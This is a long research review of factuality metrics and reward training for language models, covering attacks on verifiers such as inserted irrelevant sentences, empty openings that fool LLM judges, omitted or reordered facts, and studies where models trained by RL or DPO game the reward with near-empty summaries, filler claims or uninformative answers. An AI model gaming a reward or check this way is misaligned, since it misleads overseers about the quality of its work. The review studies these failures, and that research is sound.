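*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) repeated the irrelevant-sentence test on long documents, this time with a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck. GPT-4o inserted into each summary a source sentence unrelated to the summary's main ideas. Average scores from AlignScore and two versions of SummaC rose by 0.04 to 0.10 on all three datasets. Part of the increase is mechanical, because a summary's score is the average of its sentences' scores, and a sentence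 copied from the source is easy to verify.

The larger MiniCheck had no consistent bias, but its average score still rose by 0.07 for computer science papers and 0.01 for science-fiction stories, and fell by 0.06 for legal judgments. UniEval's scores changed by 0.02 at most. However, UniEval had been vulnerable to empty phrases in the earlier study, and Mujahid and colleagues did not test those, so a metric that passes one of these tests may still fail another.

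Newer metrics don't necessarily handle irrelevant text better than older ones. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) tested a range of summary metrics by appending unrelated sentences to summaries. Word-overlap scores, which compare a summary with a reference text, fell consistently, as they should. The metrics that researchers most often recommend as "content-aware" replacements were the least reliable at detecting the unrelated sentences.

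Using a large language model as the judge isn't a complete defence either, despite ChatGPT-DA's good results. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges that compare an answer with a reference solution. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a fairly large open model, consistently accepted answers that consisted only of an opening such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." Fine-tuning the judges on data that included such answers made them much more resistant. The judges were assessing solutions rather than checking facts, but the result shows that a judge can accept an empty phrase even when it is given a reference for comparison.

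It is hard to rank verifiers by how well they resist attack. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) surveys a separate body of research on how to mislead fact-checkers, much of which uses reworded or newly generated claims. According to the survey, the field still has no common framework with standard models, metrics and limits on how much an attacker may change.

### From an attack to ordinary training

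A successful attack proves that a bad answer can score high, but not that training on the score would lead a model to that answer. The models in the CORE experiments learned by imitating texts that researchers had designed to be empty, and FActScore was not their reward. The 83% therefore shows how much a model could gain from the trick, but is only weak evidence of how likely a model is to discover it.

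Ordinary models almost never answer a request for a biography by saying that the person breathes, so online reinforcement learning would have few such answers to reinforce. Models are much more often mildly vague or drift to a related subject, as in the answer about Leon Wildes, and reinforcement learning could start from those answers.

However, training does sometimes lead a model to an empty phrase that scores well. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* traces its discovery of the problem to a model that stopped solving problems during training and wrote only short openings, which the judge kept rewarding. A metric that survives a few hand-picked attacks may therefore still be exploitable. Ramprasad and Wallace tried a handful of phrases, whereas a training run can sample many thousands of answers and reinforce those that score well.

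### Attacks that a better verifier can't stop

A stronger verifier could learn to reject "the document discusses", but it would still have to accept "Biden is a human" because it is true. It would also have to accept the output when an attacker removes or rearranges true claims instead of adding them.

In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the most important part of an answer is missing. They had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions in a paragraph each, then make two altered versions of every answer, one without the most important piece of information and one with that information falsified. For a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the first altered version describes his campaigns and reputation but doesn't mention the Apache.

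The table shows the average scores, in percent, for questions with a single correct answer. The last two rows are metrics that Wanner and colleagues propose. Both count only the items that a language model labels as vital to the question. Vital precision uses claims from the answer, while vital recall uses a list of required facts drawn from source documents.

| Metric | Original | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
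|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Vital precision | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Vital recall | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |

FActScore was slightly higher without the key fact than with it. Weighting claims by importance made precision much more sensitive to a wrong answer but not to a missing one, because an omitted claim can't be labelled vital. Only the recall measure, which uses a list made independently of the answer, clearly detected the omission.

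When an answer omits a fact on that list, this is weak evidence that someone has tampered with the answer, because over half of the unaltered answers to these questions also omitted at least one fact labelled vital. For open-ended requests such as biographies, the figure was 87%. Wanner and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether a person's occupation matters more than their birthplace, and they leave open how much weight each claim should get. *MAD-Fact* (2025) avoids direct judgements of importance by collecting answers from several strong models and giving more weight to claims that more of the models mention. But this measures what models tend to include, which could favour common background facts over a rarely mentioned detail that the user needs.

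An answer can also mislead even when all its claims are true and nothing is missing. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) split summaries of books and television episodes into events, reordered them and had GPT-4o-mini write the new sequence as a continuous story. For example, if a man was violent before a break-up, moving the violence to after his former partner's evening out with someone else makes her seem to have provoked it.

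Zheng and colleagues measured how often a metric scores the correct summary higher than the reordered one. Guessing would achieve 50%, and FActScore with GPT-4o-mini reached 50.5%. The same model reached 64.2% when it judged each text as a whole. Larger Qwen3 models generally did better than smaller ones, so current judges may well exceed 64.2%. A stronger model inside FActScore would not help much, because the metric would still check each event separately and ignore the order. Their own metric, DoveScore, also checks the sequence of events, and it outperforms by more than 8 points the other methods that score individual claims or sentences.

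Each of these repairs addresses the attack that prompted it, which is a reason to test a metric against several attacks before relying on it. *EditPropBench* (2026) does this for a different task, updating a scientific manuscript after one of its facts has changed. Before scoring any model, it runs its metric on an empty document, an unchanged manuscript, a truncated one and one with added hedges, each with a pass mark set in advance. For a factuality metric, suitable tests would include an empty answer, a page of truisms, one fact paraphrased twenty times and an accurate essay on a related topic.

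## Early reward experiments and tuning on preference pairs

Some of the earliest evidence that a model can learn to exploit a factuality score through ordinary training comes from summarisation. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) trained a model to summarise groups of news articles, using as the reward a classifier that judged whether an article supported the summary. The classifier was right 79% of the time in testing. After reinforcement learning, more than 90% of the summaries had at most two tokens (words or parts of words).

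Pang and colleagues attribute this to a gap in the classifier's training data, which contained no summary shorter than seven tokens. But they also note that a nearly empty summary can technically count as supported. If so, even a perfect classifier would have accepted it, and the problem is the reward's lack of a term for missing content rather than the training data.

They identify three causes of reward gaming, including gaps in the training data and systematic labelling errors. They demonstrate the effect of labelling errors with a model that completes Sudoku grids and is rewarded by a classifier that predicts whether a grid is valid. In the classifier's training data, 0.05% of the examples were invalid grids labelled "valid", and these were the only grids that ended in 7. The classifier still scored 99.3% on test data, but about 85% of the trained model's grids ended in 7, and fewer than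 15% were valid.

The remaining cause is a coincidence in correctly labelled data. In one set of translations, experts had marked 98.3% of the ellipses as free of errors. A translation model trained on those labels eventually put an ellipsis into more than three quarters of its translations, despite a KL penalty with β = 0.1.

A reward model can also be wrong because it lacks the relevant knowledge. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models hallucinate about unfamiliar subjects, which makes reinforcement learning for factuality less effective. Controlling how the reward model errs on such subjects gave better results.

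### Rewarding summaries that follow from the article

A similar reward worked much better for Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. They first trained T5, a Google language model, to write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. The reward was then a classifier's log-probability that the article entails the summary. As with the all-or-nothing reward described earlier, removing a detail can make an unsupported summary supported, but adding one can't.

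Roit and colleagues tried a weaker and a stronger KL penalty, along with different sampling settings. The table shows results for the largest model, which has 11 billion parameters. All figures except length are percentages. The human ratings cover 100 articles, with three raters per summary.

| Training | Supported (classifier) | Supported (raters) | Captures what matters (raters) | Length in tokens |
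|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 63.9 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 21.7 |
| Reward, stronger KL penalty | 83.2 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 20.1 |
| Reward, weaker KL penalty | 94.7 | 56.6 | 78.0 | 17.7 |

The raters were much stricter than the classifier, but both recorded a gain of about 30 percentage points with the weaker penalty. That is good evidence that the model didn't merely learn to fool the classifier. Its summaries became 18% shorter, but raters judged that more of them captured the important points.

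Some of the improvement came from the model saying less. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the classifier's label changed during training, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail, such as the suspected crime in a report of an arrest. In 13, it had replaced a specific detail with a broader one, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts.

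Such omissions were fairly harmless in this task. The supervised model had learned from reference summaries taken from the opening sentences of BBC articles, which often contain information that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. Raters found only 23.6% of these summaries fully supported, so the model had learned to add details it couldn't know from the text. The reward was meant to remove those details, and a one-sentence summary has much less coverage to lose than a long answer.

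The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, did hack the reward. Its summaries shrank to about half the length of the references, while those of the larger models changed only slightly in length. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger starting model assigns a lower probability to uninformative summaries, so the KL penalty discourages them more effectively. But size may not be a dependable safeguard. Pang and colleagues cite a study of games and simulations in which more capable agents were better at exploiting a flawed reward.

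### Separate rewards for relevance, factuality and completeness

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) measured relevance and completeness separately from factuality. They gave a version of T5 ambiguous factual questions and passages containing the relevant information, and had it write answers several sentences long. Human annotators then marked three kinds of error: text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent; facts that the passages didn't support; and missing information.

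Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each kind of error. The relevance model gives +1 or −1 to each part of a sentence, the factuality model does the same for whole sentences, and the completeness model gives one score to the entire answer. For online reinforcement learning they used PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, with this combined reward:

> reward = 0.3 · relevance + 0.5 · factuality + 0.3 · completeness − KL penalty

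They then repeated the training, leaving out one reward model at a time. In the table, relevance and factuality are the shares of text segments in which the reward model detected no error. Completeness is an average score with no fixed range.

| Training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 97 |
| All three rewards | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
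| No relevance reward | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| No factuality reward | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| No completeness reward | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages into its answers. Without the factuality reward, it answered the question directly, ignored the passages and made up many facts. Leaving out the completeness reward had the mildest effect. The answers were concise and factual but omitted relevant information.

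Changing only the relevance weight had a similar effect. When Wu and colleagues lowered it from 0.4 to 0.2, average length rose from 75 to 110, factuality from 0.76 to 0.86 and completeness from −0.23 to 0.24, while relevance fell from 0.64 to 0.43. During training with the standard weights, factuality rose throughout. Relevance rose quickly for the first 250 steps and then declined, while completeness first fell and then rose. Wu and colleagues conclude that the rewards compete, and that relevance and completeness can be opposing goals.

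*CORE* (Jiang et al.) cites this paper, as "Wu et al., 2024", for the claim that optimising for factuality can conflict with completeness and relevance. Wu et al.'s experiments support the conflict with relevance, but factuality and completeness mostly rose and fell together. Removing the reward for either one lowered both scores, and so did giving relevance more weight. In the run without a relevance reward, however, completeness rose sharply while factuality fell somewhat.

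Factuality and completeness rarely conflicted here, probably because the model was given passages to draw on. Copying more from a passage makes an answer better supported and more complete, but also adds things the user didn't ask about. A model that answers from memory has no such source, so factuality and completeness can conflict.

The reward models were fairly inaccurate. The relevance model classified 70% of segments correctly, the factuality model classified 78% correctly, and the completeness model picked the more complete of two answers 71% of the time. All 20 sampled errors by the relevance model concerned background information, which makes answers longer. Part of the measured conflict may therefore be a disagreement about how much background a good answer should include.

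Human evaluation on 200 questions gives some independent support. Evaluators judged the model trained on all three rewards more complete than the starting model in 23% of cases and less complete in 11.5%, with ties in the rest. It also made fewer factual errors, but its relevance hardly improved. Wu and colleagues trained another model on people's overall preferences between answers, and it made far fewer factual errors than the starting model but more errors of irrelevance, repetition or incoherence.

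### How preference pairs come to favour short answers

DPO reduced the work of training on factuality scores, because developers can score a set of answers once and reuse it. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had Llama-1-7B, a small open model, write ten short biographies of each of 296 people and scored each biography with FActScore. They compared every pair of biographies of the same person, made the higher-scoring one the chosen answer, and dropped pairs with equal scores. Ten biographies form 45 pairs, so this gives at most 296 × 45 = 13,320 pairs.

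*FLAME* (2024) uses the same rule for 4,950 biographies, again ten per person, which gives at most 22,275 pairs.

The rule doesn't mention length, but length influences which answer wins. Take answers A and B about the Victorian bridge engineer, where B adds ten less certain claims to A's five safe ones. Suppose a developer samples many answers of each kind and compares their precision, with independent errors and a perfect verifier:

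| Result | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| A has higher precision | 84% |
| B has higher precision | 9% |
| Tie | 7% |

After the ties drop out, the short answer is the chosen one in 91% of the pairs.

This bias arises mostly because the extra claims are less reliable. If every claim in both answers were 80% likely to be true, the five-claim answer would win only 53% of the untied comparisons. The bias therefore depends on how quickly a model's accuracy declines as it adds detail, and on how much its sampled answers differ in length. If all ten biographies of a person have about the same number of claims, the model learns little about length from the pairs.

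DPO adds another problem because it raises or lowers the probability of a whole answer. When B is the rejected answer, training discourages its true details along with the false ones. *Mask-DPO* (2025) tries to prevent this by labelling each sentence. The model learns only from the correct content of the chosen answer and the incorrect content of the rejected one, so B's true details would no longer be discouraged. But the overall factuality score still determines which answer is chosen. If that is usually the short one, the true details that only B contains will rarely be reinforced.

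### Results for tuned models

The bias in the pairs doesn't necessarily make the model less informative. Tian and colleagues counted correct and incorrect facts separately, in biographies and in answers to medical questions. Tuning on FActScore pairs was the only method they tested that, on both tasks, produced more correct facts and fewer incorrect ones than a supervised model with no factuality training. With Llama-2-7B as the base, the error rate was 58% lower than Llama-2-chat's for biographies and 40% lower for medical questions.

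One possible reason is that the sampled answers were all short paragraphs, so a preference for brevity could have little effect. The model could then raise its score by replacing false facts with true ones.

Tian and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 check whether each fact was relevant to the question. For biographies, essentially all of them were, but this isn't very informative because almost any fact about a person fits in a biography. They used FActScore both to choose the training pairs and to count the facts afterwards. If its verifier regularly accepts a certain kind of false claim, training could make such claims more common, and the test would count them as correct.

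They also tested a score that needs no outside evidence. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, so that "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" A language model answers the question 20 times, and the claim's score is the share of those answers that match the most common one. A response's score is the average over its claims. Models tuned this way fell just short of improving both counts. Like precision, this average rises when the model leaves out uncertain claims. It also tends to be higher when the claims correspond to very easy questions.

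Other methods try to protect helpfulness directly. *FLAME* also trains on preference pairs built with a separate reward model, which scores how well each answer follows the instruction. The highest-scoring answer to each instruction becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. *FLAME* reports that the model still follows instructions as well as it did before.

In *FactAlign*, Huang and Chen extended a method that learns from answers labelled good or bad instead of from pairs, and also applied it to individual sentences. They report that their models gave more information without losing precision and became more helpful. The increase in detail is to be expected, because their main score, F1@100, rewards extra detail whether or not it is relevant.

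A DPO-trained baseline did less well in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, where its answers won only 37.8% of comparisons scored by a judge model.

### Seven models that stayed helpful

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, report better results with a method called F-DPO. They started from a general collection of preference pairs, in which the preferred answer is sometimes the less accurate one. GPT-4o-mini labelled every answer as factual or hallucinated. If the chosen answer was hallucinated and the rejected one factual, Chaduvula and colleagues swapped them. They also changed the DPO loss:

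> loss = −log σ( β · (m − λ · Δh) )

Here m is the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO formula and measures how far training has moved the model towards the chosen answer. Δh is 1 if only the chosen answer is factual and 0 if both answers have the same label. When λ is 100, the model has to favour the factual answer far more strongly than in ordinary DPO before the loss becomes small.

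Chaduvula and colleagues trained seven open models on 45,000 pairs. They tested them on held-out questions from the same collection and on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions. GPT-4o-mini scored factuality and helpfulness from 0 to 10. The table shows each score before and after training:

| Model | Factuality, held-out | Helpfulness, held-out | Factuality, AlpacaEval | Helpfulness, AlpacaEval |
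|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.80 → 8.84 | 7.90 → 8.43 | 8.88 → 8.83 | 8.50 → 8.50 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8.00 → 8.26 | 7.30 → 7.45 | 8.74 → 8.80 | 8.10 → 8.12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.26 → 7.90 | 4.76 → 7.07 | 8.48 → 8.33 | 8.21 → 8.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.40 → 7.00 | 5.57 → 7.50 | 8.60 → 8.63 | 8.40 → 8.42 |
| Qwen2-7B | 6.95 → 7.60 | 7.21 → 8.01 | 8.71 → 8.71 | 8.54 → 8.55 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.50 → 7.30 | 6.79 → 7.23 | 8.40 → 8.42 | 8.10 → 8.14 |
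| Llama-3.2-1B | 5.01 → 5.80 | 4.51 → 6.01 | 7.51 → 7.67 | 7.30 → 7.60 |

Chaduvula and colleagues say that training preserved or improved helpfulness in six of the seven models, which matches the AlpacaEval results. But factuality barely changed on AlpacaEval, so those results can't show how a large gain in factuality would affect helpfulness. The held-out questions are a better test because factuality on them rose in six models, often by a lot. Helpfulness on those questions rose in all seven.

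Qwen3-8B is the exception on AlpacaEval, where it became slightly less factual and slightly less helpful. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that it traded some helpfulness for the largest reduction in hallucinations, but that reduction occurred on the held-out questions, where the model also became much more helpful. The AlpacaEval result therefore doesn't look like a trade-off between factuality and helpfulness.

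The helpfulness score may not reliably detect omissions. The judge's instructions include completeness as a criterion, so an answer that ignored half the question would probably score lower. But they also say not to be overly harsh and to reward partially helpful answers. The judge receives only the question and the answer, with no list of facts the answer should contain. If a biography shrank from fifteen correct details to eight and still read well, its score might not change much.

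Chaduvula and colleagues don't report answer lengths or claim counts, which would help to settle the matter. They suggest that their method makes answers more cautious and concise, which would explain why the answers overlap slightly less with reference answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They also compared GPT-4o-mini's factuality scores with human judgements and found a correlation of 0.8, but they describe no such check for helpfulness.

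Even if helpfulness did improve as much as the scores suggest, F-DPO's training signal differs from factual precision in two ways that matter here. The labelling prompt instructs GPT-4o-mini to mark an answer as hallucinated if it is vague, incomplete or missing critical facts, so the labels already penalise omissions. And some of the hallucinated answers are correct answers that a model rewrote to include two or three errors. The two versions cover the same content and are probably about equally long, so training on such a pair does little to encourage shorter answers.

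## Online reinforcement learning against claim-level rewards

Unlike DPO on fixed pairs, online reinforcement learning can amplify a small habit from one round to the next. In August 2025, Xilun Chen and colleagues published what they describe as the first recipe for using it to train a model for factuality in long answers. They presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026.

Their concern was reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. On six sets of questions, DeepSeek-R1 had an average precision of 44.7%, against 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. QwQ-32B reached 38.3%, against 51.4% for Qwen-2.5-32B. Yet when GPT-4o compared the answers, it preferred DeepSeek-R1's 55% of the time and QwQ-32B's 68% of the time. Factual errors evidently have little effect on GPT-4o's judgments, which matters for interpreting the results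 below.

### A reward with three terms

The answer about Leon Wildes came from an early training experiment. The model wrote that details of his work were "not readily available", then turned to immigration law. Precision and the number of supported claims were both high, so adding a reward for detail would not have discouraged the answer. Xilun Chen and colleagues also imagine a model that recites the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question, which would score very well on both measures despite being useless.

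Their reward therefore has three terms:

> reward = S/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · W

S/(T + 1) is precision with one added to the denominator, which avoids dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. The term with λ rewards detail, but its logarithm means that each further supported claim adds less than the one before. With λ = 0.1 and natural logarithms, going from 10 to 20 supported claims adds 0.065 to the reward, while going from 40 to 50 adds 0.022.

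W is meant to capture relevance. It is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one written by the original model, and 0 otherwise. During training, the judge is the original model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which first writes its own answer to the question and then compares the two for overall quality. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1 instead of the formula's value.

With μ = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, winning the comparison adds as much to the reward as ten percentage points of precision. The relevance term can therefore only prevent drifting off topic that gains less than 0.1 elsewhere in the reward. Suppose one answer makes five claims about Wildes, four of them supported, and wins the comparison. Another makes 31 claims, mostly about immigration law, of which 30 are supported, and loses. With λ = 0, the first gets a reward of 4/6 + 0.1 = 0.77 and the second gets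 30/32 = 0.94.

### What each term changed

Xilun Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,000 questions, using the most precise of ten sampled answers to each. They then ran GRPO on about 4,000 more questions, with four answers per question. The table shows averages over the six test sets. Win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, so 50% means no difference.

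| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision alone | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

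Training on precision alone did not make the model say less. The number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 after the supervised stage, then rose by about 70% to 30.0 after GRPO. This doesn't fit the paper's introduction, which warns that optimising factuality alone leads to much shorter and less detailed answers. Training seems to have made the answers less relevant instead, since GPT-4o preferred the original ones, though something other than relevance may explain that preference.

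The reward formula helps explain the increase. After the supervised stage, average precision was 55.9%, so almost any safe general statement would have raised the score. The added 1 in the denominator also favours length. If every claim is supported, an answer with 10 claims earns 10/11 (0.91) and one with 30 earns 30/31 (0.97). That difference of 0.06 is about six times what the detail term adds at λ = 0.01.

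Adding the detail term raised both precision and the number of claims, which would be surprising if the extra claims were harder to get right. Xilun Chen and colleagues examined the answers and found more general statements that were true but less pertinent to the question, though they don't report how many. These results are what one would expect from filler claims. Inaccuracy or brevity can't easily explain the drop in win rate, because the answers had become more accurate and contained more supported facts.

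Adding the relevance term restored the win rate and lowered precision by only 1.6 points. With λ = 0.1, however, the win rate fell back to 45.7%. Xilun Chen and colleagues take this as proof that the relevance term still helps, because rewarding precision alone gave a win rate of 43.5%. But with fewer than 2,000 test questions, a gap that small could be chance, and the table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

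The evidence that the reward was hacked is stronger than the evidence that the relevance term fixed the problem. The win rate played no part in training the two runs without a relevance term, but it closely resembles the training reward for the other three, since both compare the answer with one from the original model. GPT-4o is a much stronger judge than the 8-billion-parameter model used in training, so the gain isn't just an artifact of the smaller judge. But the two judges could share biases unrelated to relevance, such as a bias toward answers with tidy headings.

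The win rate also varied across the six sets behind the 54.4% average. The model trained for precision and relevance won 65.2% of comparisons on LongFact and 59.8% on biographies, but only between 47.1% and 52.8% on the other four. These results support the paper's claim that helpfulness did not deteriorate, but not that answers improved on every set.

The DPO baseline also lost relevance, even though it was trained offline. Xilun Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and chose the pair with the largest difference in precision, provided that the two lengths differed by no more than 10%. The resulting model reached 67.8% precision and 25.7 supported claims, but its win rate was only 37.8%. Matching the lengths had preserved the amount of detail but not the quality of the answers. The win rate was 47% to 48% on biographies and LongFact, where the prompts ask about a specific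 person or thing, and 30% to 35% on the other sets.

In one example, the models were asked "What is the Bellevue Hospital Center?" The original model invented a riot and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist at the hospital. The better GRPO model omitted such details, but it gave the address twice and included a claim that is true of almost any old hospital, that it had undergone "significant transformations, adapting to the needs of the city".

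Xilun Chen and colleagues did not have people check the results, citing the cost, which an earlier estimate put at $4 per answer. They used a fast version of VeriScore, which takes under five seconds per answer, as the reward in training, and the original version, which takes about two minutes, for the final scores. This guards against exploiting one particular verifier, but not against weaknesses that both versions share. An outside check is therefore especially valuable, and Amatya and colleagues later attempted one.

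### One verdict for the whole answer

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Tong Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). A verifier checks the whole answer against retrieved documents. The reward is 1 if the verifier finds no contradictions and 0 otherwise. Scoring is two to four times faster than with VeriScore because the verifier doesn't split the answer into claims.

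Unlike VeriScore, Binary RAR doesn't penalise a claim if the evidence is inconclusive. Under the verifier's instructions, omitting information is not an error either. Before training, Tong Chen and colleagues collected up to ten web pages for each question, and the verifier receives only passages from those pages. In principle, a model could invent details that the pages don't mention without being penalised.

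They trained two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, on real user questions and compared several rewards. The hallucination rate is the share of claims that the evidence doesn't support, averaged over biographies and WildHallucinations, a set of questions about real people, places and things. AlpacaEval scores are percentages, adjusted for the judge's bias towards length. They are not comparisons with the original Qwen model, so 50% doesn't mean a tie with it.

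| Training | Hallucination, 8B | AlpacaEval, 8B | Hallucination, 4B | AlpacaEval, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.9 | 54.7 | 66.2 | 41.7 |
| DPO | 53.4 | 53.0 | 58.7 | 39.6 |
| Judge's rating as reward | 65.4 | 55.0 | 68.1 | 42.3 |
| VeriScore as reward | 40.6 | 42.2 | 46.9 | 38.4 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5 | 53.9 | 37.7 | 43.0 |

With Binary RAR, the 8B model hallucinated far less, and its AlpacaEval score fell by less than one point. The VeriScore reward reduced hallucination almost as much but lowered the score by 12.5 points. Using a judge's rating of overall quality as the reward slightly increased hallucination, which fits the earlier sign that judges overlook errors.

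Tong Chen and colleagues describe their VeriScore score as the percentage of correct claims and mention no term for detail or relevance. Their baseline thus corresponds to "precision alone" in the earlier table, where the win rate also fell, and not to Xilun Chen's full method. The result helps confirm, from another group using other models and questions, that training on precision alone makes answers less helpful. It doesn't show that Binary RAR is better than a reward that includes relevance.

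Tong Chen and colleagues normally trained for about 2,000 steps, but they stopped the VeriScore runs at 1,000 to limit the damage to other abilities. Their stated rule was to stop when any benchmark fell by more than 10%. By the time they stopped, the 8B model's AlpacaEval score had dropped by 23%.

Binary RAR shortened biographies from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. If the model had dropped claims at random, only about four correct ones would have remained. Incorrect claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0. The test counted unsupported claims as incorrect, so this drop suggests that the model was not filling its answers with details the verifier couldn't check. These counts don't show whether the 8.6 correct claims were as informative as the original 8.8. The model may have replaced some specific facts with safer ones.

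### Why the model didn't always decline to answer

"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns the full reward, and a correct answer earns no more. Even so, on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the 8B model declined only 55.2% of the time when the prompt allowed it. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, while the reported accuracies imply that correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%.

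The KL penalty explains how a reward that treats correct answers and refusals alike can produce this pattern. In the idealised solution described earlier, training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β). All answers that pass get the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same, while answers that fail almost disappear.

Suppose the original model answers a familiar question correctly 90% of the time and says "I don't know" 1% of the time. Once the wrong answers are removed, it answers correctly about 99% of the time. Suppose that for an obscure question it is correct 0.1% of the time, says "I don't know" 5% of the time and is otherwise wrong. After the same change, it says "I don't know" about 98% of the time. The reward has removed the wrong answers and left the other responses in their original proportions, without teaching the model which questions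 it can answer.

The same calculation predicts shorter long-form answers. In the earlier example about the bridge engineer, answer A had a 77% chance of being entirely correct, and the more detailed answer B had a 2% chance. If the original model writes answers like B 90% of the time and answers like A 10% of the time, keeping only the error-free ones raises the share of answers like A to about 80%, even though the penalty still favours the answers the original model wrote most often.

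### What a weak KL penalty allows

The strength of the penalty, β, made a large difference. When Tong Chen and colleagues set β to 0.001 in a separate test, the model learned to write brief, uninformative answers. Hallucination fell, but so did the AlpacaEval score. With β = 0.003, the answers stayed informative.

The paper doesn't name the model used in this test. It was probably Qwen3-4B, which the main runs trained with β = 0.003, because β = 0.001 failed in the test but gave good results for Qwen3-8B in the main runs. A threefold change in β was enough to determine whether training produced a useful model or one that exploited the reward, and the safe value apparently depends on the model. A developer would have to find it by trial and error, using a measure of helpfulness that is not part of the reward.

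Neither value offers much protection in the idealised calculation. Suppose a bare answer passes the verifier 95% of the time and a thorough one 90%. With β = 0.003, full optimisation would multiply the odds in favour of the bare answer by exp(0.05/0.003), or about 17 million. At this strength, the penalty may therefore mainly slow the drift towards short answers, so that training ends before they dominate. If so, a setting that is safe for 2,000 steps could fail in a longer run.

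The training algorithm may add to the pressure toward short answers. Tong Chen's version of GRPO divides the update from each answer by the answer's length, so it reinforces each word of a short passing answer more strongly than each word of a long one. Xilun Chen and colleagues used a version without this division, so differences between the two studies don't come from the rewards alone.

The summaries in Roit and colleagues' experiments also became shorter when the KL penalty was weaker. In closed-book training, where the model answers from memory, the KL penalty is often the only thing that preserves detail unless the reward includes a term for detail.

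### Which part of the binary reward matters

Tong Chen and colleagues argue that a binary reward inherently resists hacking because it gives no partial credit. They tested three variants, all of which reduced hallucination at a greater cost to usefulness:

- Binary VeriScore gives 1 if precision reaches a threshold of 0.5 and 0 otherwise. It remained sensitive to the style of the answer.
- Conflict-only VeriScore gives the percentage of claims that the evidence doesn't contradict. The model learned to write correct but less relevant statements.
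- Rating-based RAR asks the same verifier for a score from 0 to 10 for the whole answer. The model learned to write in styles that the verifier favoured.

Binary VeriScore is a counterexample to the general claim, because it also gives only 0 or 1 but remains open to filler. If 8 of 20 claims are supported, precision is 0.4 and the reward is 0. Adding five safe but irrelevant facts raises precision to 13/25, or 0.52, and the reward to 1. Under Binary RAR, those five facts can't compensate for an error elsewhere in the answer.

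The protection against filler therefore comes from requiring the whole answer to be error-free. Limiting the reward to 0 or 1 appears to help in another way, by leaving less room for small differences in style to affect it, as the failure of the 0-to-10 rating suggests. Neither feature protects against saying too little, as the result with β = 0.001 shows.

### An all-or-nothing reward with no KL penalty

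Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed the KL penalty in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. A long answer received a reward of 1 if the reference documents supported every claim, and 0 otherwise. They subtracted up to 0.2 for low information density and up to another 0.2 for formatting errors, so a correct, well-formatted answer with little information could still get 0.8.

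They trained Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and tested them on 100 biographies and 100 LongFact prompts. Each cell in the table gives the value before and after training. The last column is the reported number of claims multiplied by the reported share supported.

| Model and test | Claims per answer | Share supported (%) | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, biographies | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7 → 75.7 | 4.8 → 6.1 |
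| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9 → 97.3 | 20.3 → 14.3 |
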